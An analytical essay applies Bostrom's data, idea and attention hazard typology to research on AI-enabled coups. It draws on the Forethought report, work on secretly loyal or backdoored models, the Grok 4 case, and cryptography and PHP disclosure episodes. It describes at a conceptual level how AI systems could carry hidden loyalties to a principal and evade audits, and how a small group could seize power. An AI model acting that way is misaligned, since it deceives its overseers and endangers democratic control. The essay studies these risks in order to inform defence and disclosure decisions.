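# Data, idea and attention hazards in analyses of AI-enabled power grabs

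## Information hazards and the study of AI-enabled power grabs

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such risks into types, drawing many of his examples from weapons and war. The same problem now arises in a newer field, which studies how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state or make its rule permanent. Researchers publish their findings because they want governments and AI companies to close off these routes to power. But to argue that a route needs closing, they have to describe it at least in outline, and the people they fear most can read that description too.

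How harmful that is depends on what such a reader would take away, which might be a working method, an idea that had never occurred to them, or only a reminder of something they half knew. A precaution against one of these can do nothing about another. For example, cutting every technical detail from a paper doesn't remove its idea, and a paper that repeats only familiar ideas may still persuade someone to take them seriously.

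### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom limits his subject to true information. Lies and errors also do harm, but in ways he thinks obvious. He leaves out speech that works as a command, such as a dictator's order to invade a neighbour. He also leaves out information that helps someone cause justified harm, as when the police learn where a criminal is, though he grants that the criminal would consider this a hazard.

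Within those limits, he first sorts hazards by the form in which the information travels. A *data hazard* is a risk from specific details. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.

An *idea hazard* is a risk from a general idea, even when nobody supplies the details. One example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need no further guidance, because they can work out the details alone. Sometimes a demonstration is enough. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, everyone else knows that such bombs are possible, and a rival is more likely to try to build one and succeed. The idea is of little use, however, to anyone without physicists and uranium.

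An *attention hazard* is a risk from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary who wants the most effective one has to search through many of them. Anyone who singles out a few potent ones shortens that search. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, for instance, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals, even if every fact in the discussion has been in libraries for years. The better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an attacker. For the same reason, Bostrom rejects the common defence that an idea can do no further harm because it is already public. More discussion can raise the idea's salience, meaning how readily people think of it and how worthwhile it seems to pursue.

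Data, ideas and attention are three of the six modes of information transfer in Nick Bostrom's typology of information hazards. The other three involve imitation, what a message reveals about its sender, and the effect of vivid presentation. The typology also classifies hazards by the harm they cause, which ranges from strengthening an enemy to spoiling the end of a film.

Bostrom catalogues these harms but says explicitly that he does not try to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of the same information. A publication that fits one of his definitions could therefore cause a certain kind of harm, but the typology does not help estimate how likely that harm is.

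He is only slightly hopeful about research into risks. He allows that studying some danger could do more harm than good, since people who have a good idea are tempted to share it, but writes that "one likes to believe" such investigations reduce the risks they examine, on balance. He offers no evidence for this, and his wording suggests he was aware of that.

He also does not settle how to respond. One option is for scholars to decide which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or impede, with outsiders correcting their bias towards their own fields. Another is to hold to free inquiry and accept the resulting harm. He remarks that the best response to an information hazard is often no response at all, and that restrictions on information have historically often served special interests. The remark about special interests applies more strongly here than in virology, because the people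 best placed to keep an analysis of power grabs secret include the heads of government and company executives whose abuse of power it examines.

Bostrom came close to this subject when he listed research that might one day yield dangerous information, including surveillance, lie detection and a social science able to predict what sets off unrest and insurrection. He thought that, in the worst case, such capabilities could help bring about permanent totalitarianism, possibly across the whole world. In that passage he was concerned with the instruments of control and did not discuss essays about who might get hold of them.

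### The report on AI-enabled coups

The central work of that second kind is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published in April by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group that advanced AI makes possible or much easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the risk is serious even in established democracies, where coups have been rare. The report's ideas have already reached people who haven't read it through *AI-enabled power grabs*, an article based largely on the report and published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

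Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey, officials who will carry out policy and a workforce that will turn up. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to the press, and Davidson and colleagues regard this resistance as one of the main checks on power throughout history. AI that could replace these people would remove the check, because a leader would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also run robots that do physical work. In April 2025, they judged that existing models fell far short of this.

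They try to make the argument independent of several disputes in the field. A single dominant AI project would make matters much worse, but they also see a serious risk with several comparable companies. The argument applies to both democratic and autocratic states. It also does not depend much on whether researchers solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. If researchers solve it, someone could align the systems to a single person. If researchers fail without realising it, a coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

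What would turn these capabilities into a coup is one or more of three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** An AI workforce could openly obey one leader. Heads of state and executives have real authority and can press for systems that follow their orders. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when orders and law conflict, or when two branches of government disagree about what the law is. War or some other emergency would leave less time to argue about it.
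- **Secret loyalty.** A system could appear to serve the institution that uses it while in fact working for someone else. The authors worry most about executives inside leading AI projects, and they fear that outside auditors would have weaker tools, or less access, than the people they were supposed to check.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have capabilities far beyond everyone else's. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could all reduce the number of leading projects, while inside each project access might narrow to a handful of executives or officials. If capabilities were widely shared, rival groups could hold each other in check.

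The factors reinforce each other. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best systems would find it easier to secure the loyalty of other systems and to hide that loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues most fear leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They make no claim about how many such people would want to seize power. In the scenarios they consider most plausible, the person starts out wanting something much more moderate. They also suspect that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would take power if an easy chance appeared but do not plan for one.

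The adversaries in analyses of AI-enabled power grabs differ from those usually discussed in the literature on information hazards. In Bostrom's examples, the adversary lacks something, such as a sequence or a blueprint, and publication supplies it. The head of an AI company already has the models, engineers and legal advice, so the methods described in a published analysis could give them almost no uplift (increase in the chance of success). Whether publication could affect their wish to try is harder to say, but the assumption that such people are opportunistic makes this a reasonable concern.

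Much of the hope for prevention rests on the same assumption. The paper proposes three classes of mitigation. The first is a set of rules for legitimate use, written into contracts with governments and into model specs, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Under these rules, AI systems would follow the law, government systems would not serve partisan interests, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. The second class enforces the rules with technical measures, including guardrails that make models refuse to help, audits for hidden loyalties, stress tests, and security that binds senior executives as well as junior staff. The third spreads power among more people through transparency about capabilities and the use of computing power, shared decisions, stronger oversight, and wider access to AI systems.

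Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader working toward a coup could remove many of the safeguards. But they argue that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, that other powerful people would resist losing their oversight, and that abolishing a cheap, well-justified safeguard is embarrassing. An opportunist may also never consider a coup if no easy chance arises. And since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even the powerful have a reason to want protection from whoever that turns out to be.

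This last argument has to reach a wide audience, because one task the report sets for people outside government and industry is to build consensus about the risk, and they can't do that around a document that few people may read. Publicity is therefore part of the remedy, but it also creates the attention hazard, in a fairly pure form. A table in the report pairs most of the proposed rules with the particular path to a coup that each would block, and the report selected these paths because they seemed among the most plausible. Legislators need this kind of table to decide what to do first, but it also saves Bostrom's adversary some of the work of sorting through the possible paths.

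An AI-enabled coup is by definition "illegitimate", but its instigators may not see it that way. Davidson and colleagues expect them to offer legal and moral justifications, as their predecessors did, and list the belief that *not* seizing power would be catastrophic among the possible motives. A reader with that belief would regard the analysis as useful rather than hazardous, like a criminal's address in the hands of the police.

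### Secret loyalties and their principals

Secret loyalty, one of the three risk factors, has since acquired its own technical literature. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the *principal*, might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party.

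Their own summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds the condition that somebody must have caused the behaviour intentionally. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice of the same work, includes it too. The condition affects how at least one real case is classified. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. Grok 4 had a secret loyalty to Musk under the looser wording, but not under the stricter one if xAI's account is right. The stricter wording, which makes a secret loyalty an undisclosed disposition that someone has deliberately instilled, suits the study of power grabs better because a power grab needs somebody who means to do it.

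Intention also separates secret loyalty from emergent misalignment, in which a model acquires goals in training that no developer meant it to have. Kwon and colleagues think this difference gives defenders some advantage, because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary and an investigator can look for signs that a model gives one particular actor special treatment. If a loyalty is overt, such as an instruction in a published model spec to favour the developer, critics, customers and regulators can see it and object.

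Papers also differ in what they mean by "secret loyalties", which affects how to read claims that these already exist. Davidson and colleagues used the term only for systems that pursue their real controller's interests reliably and flexibly. They excluded models that merely behave abnormally on a few rare inputs, known as trojans or backdoors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term more broadly, for a range that runs from models that take one fixed action in response to one trigger to models that decide for themselves when and how to help their principal. Researchers have built examples of the narrow kind. The coup scenarios mostly require the broad kind, and when the agenda appeared in 2026 it was still an open question whether anyone could build that with current methods.

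### Coups and entrenchment

A coup is an event in which military officers or other elites take power by force or the threat of it. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Entrenchment is the removal of the checks that could end a ruler's or group's hold on power, and it often happens gradually, through formally legal steps. Political scientists have studied much of it as "backsliding", in which an elected head of state works within the system to weaken the courts, the legislature or the press. Venezuela, Hungary and Poland are the usual examples.

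Backsliding may end in an executive coup, when a leader already in office removes the last constraints on their power. A coup may also come first. Davidson and colleagues fear that its leaders could then use AI to preserve their rule and their goals indefinitely, without the help of even their closest human allies.

Power may also become entrenched without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the 2025 report, argued this in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She described three processes that reinforce one another. The first is deliberate power grabs. The second is economic change. When AI can do all valuable work, ordinary people lose the leverage that comes from having labour to sell, and a government that raises its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as governments in oil-rich autocracies do. The third is that people may lose the ability to understand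 what is happening, because events move too fast to follow without AI filters, and those filters may be biased.

Qureshi objected that voters in a country like the United States would hardly give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that nobody would take the vote away. In the future she described, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts, and the voters, who are getting richer, do not much mind. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes.

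A broader objection is that nearly everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now, so they ought to unite against it. Hadshar considers this the strongest argument against her view, but replies that they may not manage to. Change could be too fast for institutions that evolved to work at human speed, other crises could absorb attention, and high returns on capital could buy off many of those with the means to resist. People might also fail to notice a permanent shift of power, because from close up it can look like ordinary corruption.

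The distinction matters for information hazards because a coup has a plotter, who can learn from a published description. Parts of Hadshar's story have no plotter. For example, publication can hardly speed up a shift in the tax base from wages to AI revenue. But she does not think the whole process would be so impersonal. When Qureshi asked whether deliberate actors worried her more than structural forces, she said, with some hesitation, that they did, and that such actors would probably exist. Yet the methods she attributes to them are mostly strategic deals and the manipulation of public opinion, which politicians and companies hardly need a research paper to discover. The people who would learn most from an account of gradual entrenchment may well be those who would otherwise fail to notice it.

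## How to tell detail, idea and attention apart in a published analysis

Bostrom defines data, idea and attention hazards but gives no procedure for deciding which of them a paragraph poses, and most paragraphs pose more than one. Two subtraction tests can help, though they were devised for this reference and nobody has validated them.

The first step is to remove the specifics from the passage: names, numbers, methods, and the particular systems or institutions it describes. Any risk that disappears came from data, and any that remains comes from the idea or from attention. The second step is to suppose that the reader could already have found the idea in print. Any risk still left comes from attention.

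One of Bostrom's examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A paper that left out the sequence might still give a reader the idea of using that pathogen as a weapon. If a textbook already contained the idea, the paper would only draw attention to it, though that might be enough to make the reader act on it.

In symbols, let R be the risk that a passage adds, R₁ the risk that would remain without the specifics, and R₂ the risk that would remain if the idea had also been in print already. The data hazard is then R − R₁, the idea hazard is R₁ − R₂, and the attention hazard is R₂. Nobody can put numbers on these for an essay about coups. The notation only shows that one passage can have all three hazards and that they are parts of a single risk. It leaves out the benefit of warning defenders.

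The first test can overstate data hazard, because specifics also make a passage convincing. A reader may take a possibility seriously because somebody has worked out the figures in detail, even if the reader never uses them. Removing the figures then removes some attention hazard as well, which someone applying the test would wrongly count as data hazard. One check is to imagine replacing the specifics with equally impressive ones that don't work. If the reader would be just as encouraged, the originals made the possibility more salient but added little know-how.

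The second test also has a weakness, because it concerns what readers could have found, which may be far more than they had found. An idea in a footnote of an obscure journal is already in print, but moving it to a front page is close to telling people something new. This may be why Bostrom puts the word "known" in quotation marks when he defines attention hazard.

### Six kinds of passage in the Forethought report

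The table applies both tests to *AI-Enabled Coups*. The date for the second test is April 2025, when the report appeared. The reader is assumed to be the kind Davidson and colleagues fear most, someone who already runs an AI company, a government or an army.

| Passage | Risk removed by the first test | Risk removed by the second test | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the three risk factors | None | Some, for secret loyalty | Attention, with some idea |
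| Claim that loyalties could pass from one model generation to the next | None | Most of it | Idea |
| Fictional scenarios | None, since the specifics are invented | Little | Attention |
| Remarks on where detection is weak | A little | Little | Attention, with some data |
| Mitigation tables read in reverse | Very little | Little | Attention |
| AI-assisted selective law enforcement | None | A little | Attention, with some idea |

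The first test removes so little because the report contains few specifics that an attacker could use. Davidson and colleagues give more technical detail about defences. They suggest, for example, taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered it.

The clearest idea hazard is the claim that, if AI systems help to build their successors, a loyalty someone instils early could spread to systems that person never touched, including military ones. The claim includes no engineering detail, so the first test leaves it unchanged. How much idea hazard it carried in 2025 depends on whether it had already been published, because a reader who could have found it elsewhere would gain much less from the passage. Defenders need the idea too. Davidson and colleagues conclude from it that the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty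 may come long before an army buys any AI system.

The risk factors vary more in how familiar they were. Political scientists have long known that rulers depend on people who can refuse, so the risk of replacing those people with machines that can't is easy to infer. Exclusive access to a powerful technology is an equally familiar worry. Secret loyalty was less familiar, although the report cites earlier work on models that hide their goals and on backdoors designed to be undetectable.

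Repeating a published idea also adds no new idea hazard. All three factors have been available in one free report since April 2025, so a later article that repeats them, like the one from 80,000 Hours, adds only an attention hazard.

The fictional scenarios look more dangerous than they are. In one, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American programme called Project Prometheus and ends up declaring himself head of state. If we strike out Reeves, the programme and the plot, we lose nothing that anyone could use, since an imaginary army is no guide to a real one. What remains is the list of risk factors in story form. (A story may also tempt readers in a way that a list doesn't, but that is a separate hazard.)

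The remarks on detection come closest to being a data hazard, but they give only general reasons why an audit may fail, such as the auditors' weaker tools. Anyone who has dealt with auditors of any sort could have guessed most of these reasons. Remarks that named an auditor and described what it had missed would be a serious data hazard.

A plotter could read the mitigation tables in reverse, treating each missing rule as an open path, but would still need to know which rules a given company or ministry lacks, and the tables don't include that. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to be open about their safeguards against coups, partly to put pressure on those with inadequate ones, and this would in effect supply the missing information. They accept that some information could enable misuse if it were public, and would share it only with a range of trusted people. The report's main remedy,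 transparency, could therefore create more data hazard than the report itself.

Selective law enforcement is an example of entrenchment, so the reader most likely to misuse the analysis is already in office. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Davidson and colleagues point out that cheap AI labour would remove this limit, and that a leader could then enforce the law strictly against opponents. Selective prosecution is an old practice that most politicians already know about. The report adds the modest idea that a shortage of staff has been protecting people, which some leaders may not have thought of. It doesn't list suitable statutes, which would have been data.

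### Harder cases

A proof that something is feasible can carry risk even when its author withholds the method. In March 2026, researchers at Google in effect applied the first test to their own work. Craig Gidney had found a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to attack elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and much else. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that such an attack would take a few minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, or about a twentieth of earlier estimates. They withheld the quantum circuits, which are the sequences of operations the computer would perform, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets other people verify a claim without seeing the details behind it. They wanted to warn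 defenders without showing attackers how to carry out the attack.

The circuits stayed secret for two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, on building circuits that needed similar resources and were slightly better on one measure. Gidney had expected something like this. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention, and he thought the number of people working on the problem could easily grow a hundredfold in so small a field, which is an attention hazard. He added that merely knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, which is an idea hazard. His account doesn't show which contributed more. Schrottenloher also had more than the idea to work from. Four months before the proof, Gidney's group had published a paper on a different algorithm that explained how to save space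 in multiplication, which uses a large share of the resources in both algorithms.

A proof that something is feasible is, roughly, an idea hazard for people who doubted it could be done and an attention hazard for people who believed it could but had not tried. The same is true of the demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents" that Davidson and colleagues cite as evidence that secret loyalties are more than speculation.

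Schrottenloher's preprint is also an example of synthesis. A combination of public facts can be new, although authors often defend a paper by pointing out that every fact in it is public. He combined public ingredients into circuits that were not public, so his preprint had a data hazard of its own. For a synthesis, the test should therefore be applied to the conclusion. The Forethought report is largely a synthesis of political scientists' work on coups and backsliding with forecasts about AI. Most of its paths follow from that combination in a few fairly obvious steps. The claim about successive generations takes more steps, which is why its entry in the table differs.

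A ranking of familiar routes contains no new route, but it may still help someone choose among them. Davidson and colleagues' selection of plausible paths is a rough ranking of this kind. The first test strikes out specific details, and whether the order counts as one depends on where it came from. If it is based only on public material, it saves an adversary some searching and is an attention hazard. But if it draws on unpublished results, such as a company's record of which safeguards failed in testing, it is new evidence about real defences and counts as data.

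Conjectures are the hardest to classify, because Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. Most of the Forethought report is about AI systems that did not exist when it was published. If its central claim is false, and no small group could use such systems to seize an established democracy, the claim was never an information hazard in his sense, even if it inspired many readers to try. Yet the authors have to decide whether to publish before anyone can know whether the claim is true.

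A careful conjecture usually conveys at least one truth, that informed people consider the possibility serious, and an opportunist may need no more encouragement than that. How much truth matters depends on the type of hazard, and for attention hazards it hardly matters. A false blueprint doesn't work, so it carries little data hazard and may even waste an adversary's time. A false idea fails when somebody tries it, but people can die in a failed coup too.

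Two weeks after Google published its proof, the security firm Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), published its own, which appeared to do better on every measure. The firm had exploited flaws in Google's software, not made a quantum breakthrough. Google repaired the flaws, and its scientific claims stood. Because Trail of Bits explained the trick, no harm followed. If it had kept quiet, readers would have had much the same reason to believe in a more efficient attack as in Google's. Babbush and Neven had already warned that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves be an attack on a cryptocurrency, since its value depends partly on public confidence.

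Strictly, a false claim that draws attention falls outside Bostrom's definition, but anyone deciding whether to publish should still worry about it. The practical approach is to run the tests as if the conjecture were true and treat the result as conditional on its truth, as the table does.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

By the autumn of 2026 people were also speculating about what AI companies had found and not published. In October Birch (2026) remarked in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's list of 376 mathematical papers. On 28 November Cook (2026) reported in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* speculation that AI companies were holding back results too dangerous to publish, though he gave a reason to doubt it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it almost certain that the companies were sitting on "bombshells",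 and predicted that some of the new algorithms would break systems in current use. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that much of the early rumour came from people misreading Aaronson.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the call followed private warnings from leading AI companies. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US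 standards agency, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

They had thus done the first subtraction themselves, after consulting the government on what to disclose. Some risk remains, because someone looking for the same weaknesses now knows that they exist, that they lie in the mathematics and not in careless programming, and not to look for them in the post-quantum standards. Since two groups found them independently, a third could probably find them too. But defenders need nearly all of this information, because nobody will hurry to replace a system without being told that it has a flaw and that the new one doesn't share it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are bringing forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

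The second test depends on what a reader could have found by 5 December. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) had described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, so the general idea that AI can discover new attacks on cryptography had been public for just over four months. The news that such discoveries extended to systems in use was more recent, but the NSA's notice had made it public on 2 December. Most of the idea hazard therefore came from that notice. The joint statement added a few pointers and a great deal of confirmation, and its remaining risk is mostly attention hazard.

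The July publication also shows how data hazard depends on circumstances. One of the two attacks was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. According to Birch, the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that roughly halved the scheme's effective key strength, and HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme. Anthropic described this work in detail, and no production systems were affected. In December, similar detail would have concerned cryptography that people rely on, and the companies withheld it.

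Complete silence would not have removed the risk either. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and Birch had already noticed a gap in a list of papers. People can learn where to look from a gap, even though it contains no details or ideas. The subtraction tests can't classify a gap because they need a passage to start from.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published her response to the NSA's notice, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), on 4 December, and the joint statement cites it. She favours responsible disclosure, especially where people need time to repair systems already in use, but insists that caution about disclosing discoveries is different from slowing discovery down. She argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She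 also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Schrottenloher's two months partly support her point about containment.

If she is right, withholding a method gives defenders time. In cryptography, they can use that time to migrate, and once they have finished, the old attack matters much less. The comparison with power grabs is weaker here, because a democracy never finishes defending itself against its own leaders, so there is no obvious date for releasing withheld details. Restriction also gives the few companies and officials who know about flaws in widely used cryptography a small version of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about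 in the Forethought report. They recommend sharing powerful cyber capabilities first with the people who secure critical systems, and having several parties monitor even defensive use.

### Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Bostrom's wording suggests that data hazards and idea hazards differ in degree. He writes that an idea hazard exists "even without a data-rich detailed specification", which implies a scale from sparse to rich. Someone could also delete the measurements from a blueprint one at a time, and no single deletion would turn it into an idea.

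But the Google case suggests that ideas and data differ in kind, not only in their amount of detail. One of the withheld circuits uses fewer than 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, an elementary operation that largely determines the running time. Those figures give almost no help in building the circuit, but they show that the attack is feasible and what resources it would take. Gidney could have given away far more with one vague remark telling people to reread his group's paper on the other algorithm. Someone learns from an idea that a thing may be worth trying, and from data how to do it, and the level of detail is a poor guide to which of these a sentence provides.

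The distinction between detail and idea is blurry in practice, because knowing that something can be done is part of knowing how to do it. Gidney mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. The distinction also depends on the reader, since details add little for Bostrom's well-prepared developer but may be essential to someone less prepared.

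So the first test can give different results for the same sentence depending on the reader, and anyone applying it has to choose a reader before subtracting anything. The table assumes a reader who controls a company, a government or an army. A hobbyist has no frontier model to corrupt, so there would be almost no risk to subtract from.

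## Data hazard: operational detail

Operational detail about AI-enabled power grabs could be technical methods, facts about particular institutions, or plans. Technical methods are ways to alter a model, conceal the change or get past a safeguard. Facts about institutions include which checks a named company or ministry lacks and who has authority to approve what. A plan combines methods and facts into ordered steps with a timetable.

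Methods, facts about institutions and plans go out of date at different speeds. A method works wherever people use the same technology, until somebody fixes the weakness. A fact about an institution helps only against that institution, and one reorganisation can make it useless. A plan depends on both, so it usually expires soonest. Plans are also the least useful to defenders. Engineers need to know methods so they can test their models, and overseers need to know which safeguards are missing. But anyone who wants to rehearse the defence of a ministry can write their own plan for it and keep it private.

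The argument that operational detail is the main source of risk has four premises: the actor lacks the detail, the text supplies it, it works when the actor tries it, and defenders do not fix the vulnerability first. The argument is strong for the genome of a lethal virus. But if each premise is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%.

### A published handbook for coups

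Step-by-step instructions for overthrowing a government have been on sale for decades. The strategist Edward Luttwak published them in 1968 in *Coup D'État*, and Harvard University Press sells a revised edition (2016). If published detail makes coups succeed, one would expect this book to have had that effect.

The evidence that plotters have used the book is anecdotal. Stories of conspirators who owned a copy have circulated for years, but even a true one would show only that somebody planning a coup had read the best-known book on the subject. To show uplift, a historian would have to find a step that helped the plotters and that they would not have taken without the book. The records of a conspiracy are unlikely to show this, so the lack of such a case is only weak evidence that the book did no harm.

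It is easier to judge whether plotters lacked the information. Soldiers had carried out dozens of successful coups before *Coup d'État* was published in 1968, so the basic methods were hardly secret. In the 2016 preface, Luttwak writes that the essence of the coup had not changed up to the last one recorded in 2015. He found many small details to update but only one major omission, which concerned motive. The book had left out corruption as a trigger for coups, and he argues that without significant corruption, plotters who risk their lives have little to gain.

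Defenders can also read Luttwak's manual. The publisher credits it with inspiring anti-coup precautions around the world, and its page for Luttwak quotes a reviewer who praises the book's advice on counter-coups. These claims are advertising and are no better as evidence than the stories about plotters using the book. If both are true, the book helped both sides, and nobody knows which it helped more.

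It is unclear whether Luttwak's instructions would work against a rich democracy. Political Wire (2020) quotes the writer David Frum, who concluded from the book that coups are almost impossible in highly advanced societies. But in the revised edition, Luttwak considers how vulnerable stable democracies become after prolonged economic distress. He had real coups to learn from, whereas nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled one, so a plan for one published today would be untested, however detailed.

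AI does change which people lack which knowledge. The head of an AI company understands models but may know little about how an army passes orders, while a general may know little about models. A text explaining military command would probably add little for an executive who wants to control an army, because the executive needs allies inside it and they would bring that knowledge with them. The text would matter more if AI systems made those allies unnecessary.

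### What documents fail to pass on

Weapons programmes provide better evidence than coups about whether written information can give an actor the capability it lacks, because historians often know which documents a programme had. Much of the research concerns *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that the designers relied on tacit knowledge, the judgement that newcomers learn by working beside experienced colleagues. If all such work stopped for long enough, they thought, nuclear weapons might in a sense be "uninvented", and people who wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work even if the documents survived. They also pointed out that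 Britain and the Soviet Union built their first bombs no faster than the Americans had, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and the spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a description of the American plutonium bomb. This comparison probably overstates the importance of tacit knowledge, since much of the time went into producing plutonium, which no document could have provided.

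Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compared the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller efforts, including one by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Written protocols did not transfer well even between sites within one programme. Secrecy made this worse by separating people who needed to learn from each other. The same would apply to coup plotters, who have even more reason to keep participants apart.

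In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. His people assembled a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but the planned large-scale release never happened. Atanda and colleagues conclude that unrestricted publication can give malicious actors "a blueprint or motivation for action". The case is better evidence for motivation than for a blueprint, because the literature was enough to start the programme but not to finish it. However, the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan disrupted the work, so the case is not a clean test.

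A coup also depends heavily on judgments that nobody can write down in advance, such as whether a particular colonel will join the plotters or report them, and whether his troops will follow him. People learn to make these judgments by serving together for years, so an author who has never met the colonel can't supply them.

There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to software. Someone following written instructions for growing a bacterium still needs the skill to carry them out. A computer program is itself a text, so anyone can copy it exactly, and it does the same thing on any suitable machine, even if the user lacks its author's skill. Software is also much easier to test. A programmer can try something a thousand times in an afternoon, in private, and find out each time what went wrong. A bad batch in a fermenter can set a project back by weeks, and a coup plotter who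 fails may not get another attempt.

Even software work requires some tacit knowledge. Engineers who train large models rely on experience that they don't publish, and a program that attacks one kind of server may need careful rewriting for another. But if AI took over the work of the people a usurper now needs, their tacit knowledge could be copied too. The usurper would also no longer need to judge the colonel if a program did the colonel's job.

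### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent emergency in web security shows how well the argument about detail holds for software. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that in 2024 researchers found bugs in PHP that looked worrying but went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. According to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), a small team of maintainers had known about the flaw all along, so it was not news to them in October.

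In August 2026 the security firm Calif identified the flaws as critical through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted cybersecurity models. The firm also developed working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. According to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026), the companies involved tried to keep the matter quiet until patches were ready because such models can quickly produce exploits for new flaws. They planned to give fixes to the largest web hosts first and release them to everyone on 21 October.

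Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details of the vulnerabilities leaked one day early. Chainguard also shipped fixes before the agreed time. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports do not withstand scrutiny and that the decision was wrong. The leak cannot explain the earliest attacks, because Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

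After the patches were released, there were many attempted attacks but very few confirmed successes. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running count from a network of decoy servers, lists about 209,000 attempts from 414 internet addresses between 21 and 28 October. GreyNoise confirmed two successes, both from the same address on 28 October. These figures don't give a success rate, because GreyNoise could confirm a break-in only on the decoys it had left vulnerable. By the next day, the number of confirmed successes had risen to six, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

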